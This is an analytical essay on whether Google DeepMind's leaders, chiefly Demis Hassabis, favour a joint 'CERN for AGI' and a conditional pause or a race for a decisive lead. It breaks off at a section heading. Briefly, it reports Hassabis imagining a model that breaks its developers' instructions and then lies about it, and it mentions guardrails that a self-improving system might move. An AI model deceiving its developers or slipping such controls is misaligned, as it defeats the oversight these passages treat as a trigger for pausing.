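# Google DeepMind's leaders on building AGI jointly and on competing for a lead

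## DeepMind, its leaders and the two strategies

Google DeepMind is Google's London-based artificial intelligence laboratory. It builds Gemini, the family of general-purpose models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. Along with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, it is one of a small group of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. DeepMind has aimed from the start to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can do.

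Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and led it for sixteen years. He has long held that an international scientific collaboration like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, should take the last steps to AGI, rather than rival companies working separately. Over the same years, he ran one of the companies competing to reach AGI first. He may want the collaboration and have been forced by circumstances to compete. He may also have planned to win all along, in which case his talk of CERN expresses a regret that requires no action from him. Judging between these readings requires knowing something about the company, who speaks for it, and what "collaborating" and "leading" would each involve.

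Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In a conversation at Stanford's business school that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled the business plan they took to investors: "step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else". He explained that solving intelligence meant building AGI. They began with a couple of million dollars and a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Google bought the company in 2014. Two years later DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. DeepMind then turned to biology with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, based in California, to form Google DeepMind.

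### The people and their posts

Since August 2026 Hassabis has been chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He also leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who joined DeepMind in its early years and started its deep learning team, now runs the laboratory as senior vice president. He reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and oversees the development of Gemini, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a message to staff from Pichai and Hassabis. Hassabis, the leader who talks most about collaboration, therefore no longer has day-to-day charge of what the laboratory builds, although he still advises those who do. The change may be smaller than it appears. Peers wrote in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind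 from day to day.

Legg is still at DeepMind, as chief AGI scientist. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he, Hassabis and James Manyika became the directors of the DeepMind Institute, a new platform for essays about AGI, and that Legg is its managing editor. Manyika is president of research, labs, technology and society at Google, DeepMind's parent company, and did not rise through DeepMind itself.

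Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began in Oxford. He then joined DeepMind, where he has directed work on frontier safety and governance. Much of the academic thinking about races between AI developers began with him and people he worked with. Suleyman, the third founder, left DeepMind in 2019 for a job at Google and left Google in 2022. He co-founded a start-up, Inflection AI, and in 2024 went to Microsoft to head its consumer AI division, and he has since been a competitor of DeepMind.

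The name "DeepMind" can blur the differences between Hassabis, the laboratory's researchers and Google. Hassabis gives his opinions on how the world should handle AGI in interviews and essays under his own name. The researchers publish papers whose assumptions he may not share. Google owns the laboratory, pays for its computers and answers to shareholders. When Pichai wrote to staff in August that "we have to accelerate all this work", he was speaking for Google. Neither his statements nor Hassabis's should be attributed to the other.

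### What AGI means and how near they think it is

Hassabis uses AGI to mean AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. High scores on narrow tests would not meet that standard. His proposed test, which he calls the Einstein Test, is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The DeepMind Institute's launch essay, which he signed with Legg and Manyika, has nearly the same definition. In it, the three directors say that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, and they expect those gaps to close soon.

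Legg also uses a lower threshold, which he calls minimal AGI. Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI*, a summary of an interview with him, defines it as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. An agent could meet this standard without being able to derive general relativity, since most people can't.

This difference matters when comparing their forecasts. At Stanford, in the first half of 2026, Hassabis expected AGI around 2030, give or take a year. By October he expected it in two to three years, between late 2028 and late 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in a *Wall Street Journal* profile summarised in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Kanchwala adds that the press has attributed several different earlier figures to him, so the exact path of his estimate is disputed, though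 not its direction. Legg told the *Financial Times* in September that it was too early to declare AGI achieved. In late November he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 above 50%, provisionally at 65%, according to *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). Legg's date is earlier, but his milestone is also easier to reach, so the two men may not disagree.

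Both forecasts leave little time to organise a collaboration. The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a joint European laboratory in December 1949. Twelve states signed CERN's convention in 1953, and its first accelerator started up in 1957, nearly eight years after the proposal, at a time when no company was competing to build the same machine. Anyone who accepts Hassabis's October forecast and wants a new international institution to build AGI has to explain how governments would do it in under half that time, or how they would persuade the companies to wait. A short timetable also gives a laboratory that has fallen behind fewer years to catch up, so the current order of developers is a better guide to who will build AGI first. Hassabis has called the remaining years a "precious window", in remarks that TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* reported in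 July 2026.

### Two strategies and a mixed case

In the collaborative strategy, rival developers merge or coordinate their work before any of them reaches AGI. The full version is a joint project, known as a "CERN for AGI", in which one international body carries out the last stages of AGI development in place of rival companies. In looser versions, the companies stay separate but agree on common tests or a common pace. An agreement made after one developer has AGI falls outside this strategy, because by then that developer may no longer need the others' consent.

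At Stanford, Hassabis described the full version of the joint approach as what he would have done with a magic wand. The best researchers would have worked in one facility and criticised each other's steps, and AGI would have arrived "maybe 10 years later". Meanwhile, they would have turned parts of the work into specialised tools like AlphaFold, so that patients and scientists would not have had to wait for AGI to benefit. The industry did not take this path, and his description does not settle whether he thinks anyone still could.

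The competitive strategy is for one developer to get ahead and use its lead. The lead is the time the next developer will need to match the leader's present model. A lead is decisive if it is large enough for its holder to determine what rivals can do afterwards. No fixed number of months makes a lead decisive. A year might be too short if rivals can copy the leader's methods and buy the same chips, but a few months might be enough if the leader's AI takes over much of the work of building its successor and each generation arrives faster than the one before. Researchers call that process recursive self-improvement. "All the leading labs are quite focused on that," Hassabis said in May 2026, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). At the time he saw "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive.

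A company can want to be ahead without wanting a decisive lead. In his August message to staff, Hassabis wrote that the company had "all the ingredients to lead from here" and that he believed it would. The sentence, from a paragraph about the strength of the business, sets a goal for products and models but does not specify what Google would do with a lead.

A developer can also combine the two strategies. It competes to be first and then, near AGI, uses its lead to pause and test its systems for a while, or opens them to outside scientists and rivals. Someone who holds this view can call for collaboration and compete hard without contradiction, because competing puts them in a position to collaborate on good terms.

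An example shows why the lead has to come first. Suppose developer A is on course to build AGI in January and developer B in July. If A spends four months on safety tests before taking the last step, and B carries on as before, A finishes in May, still two months ahead, and the world's first AGI has been through the tests. If B was on course for February instead, the same four months put A three months behind, and the first AGI comes from a developer that did no such tests. A has lost its lead, and the world has gained little from its caution. A lead also matters for sharing, because a developer in front has something its rivals want and can ask for conditions in return, while one that trails has much less to offer. A developer doesn't need a lead to join a pause that every rival joins at the same moment, because nobody's position changes.

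Hassabis calls the situation a prisoners' dilemma, the standard game theory example in which two parties would both do better by cooperating, but each gains by defecting. A developer that takes longer to make its model safe falls behind one that releases without taking that time. He describes two such races happening at once, one between companies and one between the United States and China, so even with a lead over OpenAI, DeepMind could not safely pause if a Chinese laboratory were close behind.

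The mixed case looks exactly like the competitive strategy until the very end, because a laboratory that means to stop near the finish will hire the same people and build the same data centres as one that means to press on. The promise to stop also gets harder to keep as the lead grows, because the leader then has more to give up. The mixed case also assumes that the laboratory will gain a lead. In August 2026, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company in that position has no lead to give up.

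When people discuss how AI developers might coordinate, they tend to reach for institutions that already exist.

- **CERN**, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a laboratory in which member states pool their money to build particle accelerators too expensive for most of them to build alone. Physicists from many countries run experiments there together and publish the results openly.
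- **The IAEA**, the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, and helps countries to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. It can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, but it has no force of its own with which to stop one.
- **FINRA**, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that brokerage firms dealing with the American public must join and pay for, and it writes rules for them, examines them and fines or expels those that break the rules. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

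Of the three, only CERN does the scientific work itself. An IAEA or a FINRA for AI would leave the companies competing and set limits on how they compete. Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight is much closer to FINRA than to CERN.

### The evidence and its weaknesses

Most of what anyone knows about the leaders' wishes comes from their public statements, which are easy to make. A chief executive who calls for collaboration gives up nothing unless a rival accepts, and the call may help him with regulators and recruits. At Stanford, Hassabis suggested that there might be "ulterior motives", such as raising money, behind some of the industry's messaging about AI, and outsiders can reasonably ask the same about him. Older statements deserve somewhat more weight because they predate the present race. In *General Purpose Learning Machines* (2015),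 Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman wrote that they had been arguing for years that people should take the safety and ethics of AI seriously. That was seven years before ChatGPT, although Google already owned their company.

Theoretical models of an AI race have a different limitation. They can show what a developer with certain aims would do and whether a promise to pause would hold, but not which aims Hassabis has.

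Insider accounts give a closer view of motives, but they are partial, and people who have left a company have their own reasons for remembering it in a certain way. The fullest recent account is Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, published in March 2026. A review of it on tianpan.co (2026) retells a story from Hassabis's years as a doctoral student. He read *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy genius who must take responsibility for the survival of humanity, and felt that someone had finally written a book about him. The story is revealing if accurate, but only Hassabis can confirm what he felt.

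Written documents are firmer because anyone can check the wording, but they may not bind the company. The DeepMind Institute attaches a notice to its essays, including those by Hassabis, saying that they reflect their authors' ideas and "should not be read as Google's official view". A research paper commits its authors to an argument but does not commit Google. Even the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's published rules on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do when a model reaches them, is a policy that the company wrote for itself and can rewrite.

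The remaining evidence is conduct, which costs money and is hard to fake but usually has more than one cause. From outside, a model that a company holds back for safety looks much like one it holds back because it is not good enough. Hassabis's change of post is also hard to interpret. He told staff that he wanted time to help shape the arrival of AGI. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported the move alongside a flagship model months behind schedule and the loss of senior researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both accounts may be true, and the move alone does not show how much each reason counted.

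## Public calls for a CERN for AGI and a pause if all agree

### From a pause to a CERN, 2022 to 2024

In March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the mathematician Hannah Fry asked Hassabis whether DeepMind had a responsibility to pause its work at some point. "Potentially," he replied on *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022), the laboratory's own series. He said he had always imagined that in the "gray zone" shortly before AGI, it might be best to stop improving the systems' performance and study them in detail, perhaps even proving mathematically what they could and could not do. He wanted the world's best scientists to do this together, an idea he called "Avengers assembled", after the superhero films. He had already raised it with the mathematician Terence Tao, and told him that it was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

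Hassabis did not say who would pause. Fry had asked about DeepMind, and Hassabis did not mention competitors, so he may have meant that DeepMind could decide to pause on its own. His call on "all the world's greatest minds", however, suggests something wider. A listener on the forum LessWrong asked which he meant. Hassabis had named signs that AGI was near, such as a system producing a truly original idea or a scientific theory that held up. The listener asked how he knew that these signs would come early enough to leave time for the proofs, and why the scientists should wait for them if the problem was so urgent.

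In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, Hassabis told the *Guardian* that the world should start with something like the IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate science for governments. Eventually he would like "a Cern for AI safety" that would do safety research, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI systems, according to DailyAI's *DeepMind's CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023). He did not say that this CERN would build AGI or that the companies would have to stop building it. He also warned that none of the comparisons was "directly applicable" to AI, according to Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* (2023).

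Early in 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked Hassabis on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether a private company would still control AI once it was superhuman. Hassabis answered that the technology was bigger than any one company or even the whole industry. He wanted governments, academics and civil society to help decide how people should use it, with a discussion "at sort of the UN level if possible". That would give the public a say over the finished systems but would not mean building them jointly.

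Patel also asked Hassabis what would make him stop training Gemini 2, the next model. Hassabis imagined a system in a secure test environment doing something its developers had told it not to do, and then lying about it. "Then you would ideally pause," he said, and find out why before going on. He did not make this pause conditional on what other companies were doing.

When Fry interviewed him again for DeepMind's podcast later in 2024, he said he still thought a CERN for AI was the best path for the final few years of work on AGI. Countries would cooperate to find safe designs, and afterwards different countries and people could have their own AGIs. This CERN would be temporary, and it would do more than the 2023 version, which would only have studied safety.

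### The obstacle of geopolitics, 2025

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. Hassabis told Axios that week that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, and that rules work only when most nations agree to them. "But it has to be international," he said, or nations would compete with each other. He offered no specific plan for bringing nations together, and he pointed to a discouraging precedent. "Just look at climate," he said. "There seems to be less cooperation."

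He returned to both subjects in April, in an interview that Perrigo (2025) published in *Time* as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. The question that kept him up at night was cooperation on the final steps to AGI, "not just between countries, but also between companies and researchers". He thought AGI was perhaps five to ten years away. He also said that he did not expect collective action on climate change to come quickly enough to make a meaningful difference, and that technology, with AI's help, would have to solve the problem. Governments have been negotiating over the climate for more than thirty years, while on his estimate the cooperation he hoped for on AGI would have to come within about ten.

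At the South by Southwest festival in London on 2 June, Hassabis said that any meaningful arrangement needed international cooperation, because companies and governments in many countries do the research, host the data centres and use the results. He said such cooperation was "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", according to an AFP report published by Aletihad as *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'* (2025). He also called for "smart, adaptable regulation" that could change with the technology.

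### The hunger strike and the answer at Davos

In early September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Days later, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began his own outside Google DeepMind's office in Pancras Square, London. According to The San Francisco Standard (2025), Trazzi thought the stakes were too high for companies to keep building frontier models, even with technical safeguards.

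His opening statement, reposted on LessWrong in Remmelt (2025), *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, described an emergency and accused DeepMind, Anthropic and others of racing to create ever more powerful systems. He asked DeepMind's managers, directors and employees to do everything they could to end the race. He asked Hassabis for much less, a public statement that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. This is a conditional pause, an offer to stop or slow down if every relevant rival does so too.

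Some critics on the forums thought Trazzi was pressing the wrong people. One wrote that the other companies would almost certainly not agree to stop unless the US government told them to, so Trazzi would do better to get the laboratories to ask the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China stopped too.

Four months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg put nearly the same proposition to Hassabis. She asked whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulators and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he said. He then described his old dream of an international CERN in which the best minds would "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way", with philosophers, social scientists and economists alongside the technologists. He added that a pause by one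 company, one country or even the whole West was "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. The exchange appears in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

Supporters of a pause welcomed the answer, which met most of Trazzi's request. But Trazzi wanted a commitment that DeepMind will halt, and Hassabis said that he thought he would advocate a pause. He was giving his own opinion and did not commit Google, which owns the models. Trazzi's condition was that the major AI companies agree. Chang's question assumed that they would, and Hassabis replied with a harder condition, that the whole world agree. Within a few sentences, he also moved from a pause, in which nobody takes the final steps for a while, to a CERN for AGI, in which scientists take them together.

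Hassabis had discussed the pace of development publicly that week with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). He wanted an international understanding on, for example, minimum safety standards for releasing models. He thought it might be good to go slightly slower than even his own forecast, which was longer than Amodei's, so that society could get the transition right. "But that would require some coordination that is hard," he said. Amodei replied that he preferred Hassabis's timeline.

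The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, said that a CERN-like organisation was "a million years from where we are", and suggested that Amodei could just slow down. Amodei said that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. His remedy was to stop selling advanced chips to China. He said that would leave a race between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out.

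### Spring 2026

By April, Hassabis was describing his own influence more modestly. "We're only one actor in this now," he said at an event in London (Ahmed, 2026, *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*). He said there were five or six other leaders, as well as the Chinese laboratories. He had a "gnawing feeling" that reaching AGI safely mattered much more than the commercial race, and he wanted more international coordination on safety, though he again called it very hard.

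At Stanford in May, he said that with a magic wand he would have chosen a CERN-like facility. It was the first time in this record that he spoke of the joint project mainly as an option that had been missed. He blamed chatbots for the change. He had not expected a system to learn so much about language from internet text, without a body or a simulated world to act in. Once it could, he said in the conversation, which McDowell published, AI became a product that companies could improve with engineering and money, and the competition became "pretty life or death" for them. He still hoped for some cooperation, and he wanted more forums where laboratory heads could talk candidly. The same month he told Axios that he was discussing possible safety measures with other laboratory leaders, but he declined to say what they were.

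Hassabis and Amodei then called for a narrower coalition, led by the United States, at the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. China is not a member of the G7. Hassabis had said in January that a pause by the West alone would be no use, so the coalition was either a first step towards a wider agreement or a sign that he had scaled back his aims. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that his July proposal also gave Washington the central role.

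Throughout these four years he held that work just before AGI should be done differently from earlier work, and more like careful science. His view of who must act first changed more. In 2022 and 2024 he talked about a pause without mentioning rivals. From 2025 he said other governments would have to agree first, which left the decision to them rather than him, and each time he added that they were unlikely to agree. This change fits how the industry developed, since a pause by DeepMind would have slowed the field much more in 2022 than in 2026.

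### Legg, Silver and Suleyman

Shane Legg has talked in public more about when AGI will come than about who should build it. On DeepMind's podcast in 2022, he said he had always thought there was a roughly even chance of AGI by around 2030. Hassabis said in the same series that he would not be very surprised to see AGI "in the next decade or two". In 2024 Patel reminded Hassabis that Legg's forecast was 2028, and Hassabis declined to name a year. A forecast as short as Legg's leaves governments less time to set up a joint institution and makes what each laboratory does by itself more important. Hassabis told Patel that people like Legg chaired the safety councils inside DeepMind.

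In the 2022 series, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, described a future that is harder to reconcile with a single project. He thought that many forms of intelligence might emerge, each pursuing its own target, and that "it's okay" if some AIs control satellites while others sail boats or play chess. He was defending the technical claim that training by reward could lead all the way to AGI, and did not discuss who should do the training, so his view contrasts with Hassabis's partly because they were discussing different subjects. Hassabis also expects many AGIs in the end, but he wants scientists to agree on safe designs first.

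In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who had by then left Google, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for an international body modelled on the IPCC to monitor AI, as International Business Times' *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported. Hassabis proposed such a panel as a first step towards a body like CERN.

### The argument and its premises

Hassabis has never set out his case in full in one place. Put together from these interviews, it runs as follows.

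1. The final steps to AGI carry the most risk.
2. Developers who are racing take too little time over those steps.
3. A joint project would remove the race.
4. A company or country that stops alone achieves nothing.
5. So the world must agree before anyone stops.

He thinks the final steps are dangerous. Systems will become more autonomous, he told Perrigo, and people will need guardrails that a highly capable, self-improving system cannot move. Prominent scientists disagree about how large the danger is, and he takes this as a sign that nobody, himself included, knows enough to measure it. On the 2022 podcast, he also said that one of his biggest worries was what people would do with AI "on the way to AGI". If much of the harm comes from misuse of weaker systems, a project that begins near the end will be too late to prevent it.

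He defends the claim about racing better than his others. He explains the mechanism as a prisoners' dilemma, and Amodei, a direct competitor, said at Davos that he would like more time but could not take it. Amodei's statement is useful testimony, although both men have an interest in saying that others force them to move fast.

Hassabis says a joint project would end the race but gives little argument for this. He mostly describes how well the scientists inside it would work together. That would remove competition among those who joined, but not from a company or government that stayed out, unless the project could stop them or stay well ahead of them. CERN has never had this problem, because no company makes money by finding a particle first. An auditor like the IAEA, which Hassabis suggested in 2023, might detect an outside project, but someone else would have to shut it down.

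Hassabis gives two reasons for his claim that stopping alone is useless. AI crosses borders, so a dangerous system built anywhere can do harm everywhere, and developers who carry on gain on those who stop. These reasons show that a lone pause would leave much of the danger in place, but not that it would be "no use". A developer with a long enough lead could stop for tests and still be first. If its system had begun to lie to its engineers, the developer would want to stop regardless of what others were doing, as Hassabis himself told Patel. His claim is closer to the truth for a developer with no lead.

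Hassabis's conclusion that the whole world must agree first also assumes that partial agreements are worth little. Amodei disputed that assumption at Davos. Rather than wait for China's consent, he would slow China down by denying it chips, then settle the pace among a few companies. Hassabis softens his conclusion when he says that the world might agree only on minimum standards, which would leave the companies separate and competing. Even minimum standards may be difficult to agree on. At Stanford he said that the leading scientists would not agree today on a short list of the checks that AI needs, so governments that were ready to sign an agreement would not yet know what it should require.

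### What the proposal leaves open

Hassabis has at different times described the trigger for these proposals as a gray zone, a model that lies and "this threshold moment of AGI arriving". A laboratory could discover on a single day that a model lies, but people might argue for years about whether a scientific idea is truly original. He has not said who would decide that the moment had come. Since an institution takes years to create, governments would have to start well before any of these signs appeared.

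A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A joint project would need a place to keep the weights and a rule about who could take a copy. It would also need an enormous number of chips, most of which belong to companies. In 2024 Hassabis expected Google to have "the most compute by far of any sort of research lab" that year. Google would therefore have been among the largest contributors to a joint project then, but he has not said on what terms it would contribute.

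Hassabis would involve "all of society", but that doesn't necessarily mean letting everyone decide. CERN gives each member state one vote. Under that rule, a group of small countries could outvote the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, and an American government would probably not accept this for AGI. Weighting votes by money or computing power would leave most of humanity with little say.

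CERN's convention rules out work for military requirements. When Google bought DeepMind, Hassabis obtained a pledge that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, but Google has since dropped that policy. Hassabis defended the change, telling Perrigo that the world had become more dangerous and that he planned to work with governments on areas such as cyber defence. He has not said whether a joint project would also do such work. Members who suspected each other of military plans would have a strong reason to withhold their best work from the project.

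The joint facility that Hassabis described at Stanford would have built general systems, and Google's Gemini is one. He did not say whether Google would stop developing Gemini, hand it over or keep selling the current version, and the decision would be Google's anyway. A LessWrong commenter saw this problem in the 2022 interview, arguing that Google's management would simply overrule Hassabis if he wanted to pause when serious money was at stake.

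### Does the offer cost anything?

Wright wrote that the answer at Davos was "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expects all the other players to agree any time soon. Game theorists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. A leader who sincerely wants a pause and one who intends to win the race can both say they would stop if everyone did, and neither expects to have to. The objection is stronger because Hassabis has said repeatedly that the necessary cooperation is unlikely, and since Davos he has asked for the agreement of the whole world, including governments he has no influence over.

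He was already talking about a pause in 2022, before the chatbot race and before a hunger striker protested outside the office, which is modest evidence that he was sincere. He also seems to have done some less public work towards coordination. In the Davos interview, he said he was on good terms with nearly all the leaders of the leading laboratories and cited close work with Anthropic on safety and security protocols. Outsiders cannot tell how much these contacts have achieved.

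A conditional offer can be useful even when it is easy to make. Suppose the heads of three companies would each prefer a general pause to a race, but each believes the other two would refuse. None of them will propose a pause, and each can tell regulators that the idea is hopeless. If all three say publicly that they would accept one, they can no longer use that excuse, and a government considering a binding rule knows that the industry would not be hostile to it. Trazzi's demand could have achieved roughly this if other companies had made the same statement.

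The reply has a limit if the situation is a prisoners' dilemma, as Hassabis describes it. Each side would gain by breaking the agreement even when the others kept it, so three sincere statements would not sustain a pause unless someone checked compliance and punished violations. The offer is therefore much more useful as a request for enforcement than as a promise.

At Davos, Hassabis gave his personal support for a pause without specifying which companies and countries would have to agree or what inspections Google would accept in its own data centres. He could have made a stronger commitment by having Google put those terms in writing. Rivals could then have accepted or refused the offer, and Google would have had something to lose if they accepted.

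## What theory says about joint projects and conditional pauses

Hassabis's position combines a joint project with a promise to pause if others do. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately. Work on institutions covers what a CERN for AI would do and who would run it. Work on races, much of it in game theory, covers when a self-interested developer would stop if others did.

### How CERN works and how AI differs

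After the Second World War, scientists including Niels Bohr lobbied European governments to found CERN, because most countries could not afford accelerators alone. Its member states fund it, with richer countries paying more. It had 23 members when Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, assessed the idea of a CERN for AI. Each member sends two delegates to CERN's council, one representing its government and one its scientists, but has a single vote, and decisions pass by simple majority. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped design and build CERN's biggest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, over about a decade.

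Like a particle accelerator laboratory, a frontier AI institute would need equipment that few can afford, though the two differ in other ways. The institute might even grow faster, because it can add chips a rack at a time.

CERN's results have little commercial value, and it gave away the World Wide Web, which its staff invented. The members of a joint AGI project, by contrast, would have to divide the income from what might be the most valuable product ever made. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, sets out one of the most detailed plans for such a project in his essay *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He says he ran out of energy after 10,000 words, so he left the commercial terms open.

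CERN's members also have little reason to fear each other's research, whereas governments expect advanced AI to decide wars. Brundage calls military use one of the hardest parts of his plan and offers two options. The project could exclude military work while states negotiate separate arms control agreements for weaker systems, or it could allow defensive work and share the results so widely that no region gains an offensive advantage. Both options require cooperation between the United States and China, where most of the leading laboratories are. Chatham House says founding an international body is arguably harder now than it was just after 1945.

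CERN had no private rivals, but a public AI project would start far behind firms that already have the chips, staff and models. Unless those firms joined, it would spend years catching up. In early 2025 the European Union capped its spending on computing power for a single "AI factory", a shared computing centre, at €400 million. That would buy about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips, according to *Building CERN for AI*, a plan from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. OpenAI was then building clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

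The last difference is secrecy. CERN publishes openly, which helps its members trust it, but an AGI project could not safely publish its model weights. Brundage would start with security strong enough to stop the most capable attackers. He would also experiment with dividing knowledge of the algorithms among separate teams, so that one leaker could not take all of it. He wants the organisation itself to stay open, since outsiders might see a secret project as an attempt to race ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is also likely to promote secrecy, making public debate about the risks harder. A joint project would remove the commercial reasons for secrecy but keep the security reasons.

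### Four institutions in a paper from DeepMind's researchers

In July 2023, DeepMind researchers Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe published *International Institutions for Advanced AI* with eight colleagues from elsewhere. The paper compares four kinds of international body that AI might need.

| Institution | Precedents | What it would do | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC | Establish what experts agree on about AI's risks and benefits | There is little research to assess, and states may politicise the findings |
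| Advanced AI Governance Organization | International Civil Aviation Organization, IAEA | Set safety standards, help states to apply them and perhaps check compliance | Standards may lag behind the technology, and states may not join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Buy or build advanced AI and give more countries access to it | Wider access may spread dangerous capabilities |
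| AI Safety Project | CERN; ITER, the fusion experiment | Give leading researchers the chips and models they need for safety research | Companies may refuse access, and researchers may leave the companies where they are most useful |

Three months later, Hassabis suggested bodies to the *Guardian* that match three of the four rows. He may have taken the ideas from his own researchers.

None of these bodies would take the last steps to AGI in place of the companies. The Collaborative might develop frontier systems, but its purpose would be to spread access to them. The Safety Project, the only one modelled on CERN, would study systems that companies had built and agreed to share. The researchers closest to Hassabis used CERN as a model for something much smaller than his joint project.

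Ho and colleagues had doubts even about the smaller version. Safety researchers may do their best work beside the people who build the systems, and a prestigious international project could draw them away from the companies whose models are most dangerous. They suggest joint appointments to address this. Giving outside researchers access to the models is a harder problem. A researcher who can inspect a model's weights may be able to copy them, and one who can only send it questions may still collect enough answers to train an imitation. Companies would be reluctant to take that risk with their most valuable property.

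Some safety research can avoid the problem. Testers can look for dangerous capabilities by questioning a model without access to its weights. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, needs the weights but may not need the newest model. Ho and colleagues conclude that it "remains to be seen" whether the project would be the best way to make AI safer. Three of them worked for a company that would have to give the project access to its models, so their own employer could help remove this obstacle.

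### Three projects under one name

People who call for a CERN for AI mean at least three different things: a safety laboratory, a regional competitor and a global AGI monopoly.

Chatham House assesses the idea of a safety laboratory much like the AI Safety Project. It could produce shared tests of reliability and tools for auditors, which companies have little reason to pay for. It could also give scientists a career outside the large technology firms. But it probably wouldn't control the most capable systems, so it would depend on companies to tell it what they had found, and by then the findings might be out of date. Technical tests also wouldn't reveal harms that appear only once people use a system. Chatham House considers the idea credible for some parts of safety research but warns that it may prove "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary".

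CFG proposes a regional competitor. Its members would at first be the countries of the European Union and European Economic Area, with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and it would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. It would be a Joint Undertaking, a legal form for European research partnerships, controlled by a board of member countries and advised by two panels of independent experts. CFG wants it to strengthen Europe's economy from the first day and "one day responsibly push the envelope" on the world's most advanced systems. It would research how to make AI trustworthy, but also sell licences and rent out computing power. CFG does not ask Google or OpenAI to stop, so they would face another rival if it succeeded.

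Brundage's plan is the closest to what Hassabis describes. Under it, a small coalition of companies and countries would grow until its project led the world in AI.

1. The members develop secure chips and data centres together.
2. They pool their safety research, test each other's models and agree on how much risk to accept.
3. They combine their computing power and methods to take AI well beyond human intelligence.
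4. They distribute the benefits, mostly through weaker versions of the system.

This plan needs a large lead so that the project could stop for as long as safety required without a careless outsider overtaking it. Brundage would leave less capable AI to other companies, so the monopoly would cover only the most capable systems.

He also explains how rivals might begin without trusting each other. One company commits 1% of its computing power, a second does the same, the first raises its share to 3%, and so on, so that nobody takes a large risk at once. Members could also sign contracts that take effect only once enough others have signed, which applies the idea of a conditional pause to joining the coalition. He wants the United States to lead, with early help from the countries that make chips and chip-making machines, and thinks the coalition cannot put off the question of China for long.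 He admits that nobody has worked out a version detailed enough for governments to adopt.

The three projects would affect a race in different ways. A safety laboratory would try to make each step less dangerous without changing how fast the companies move. A regional competitor would add another developer to the race. Only the monopoly could end the race, and only if the leading developers joined it. Listeners who agree with Hassabis when he speaks of a CERN may therefore have different projects in mind.

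### Who would control a single project

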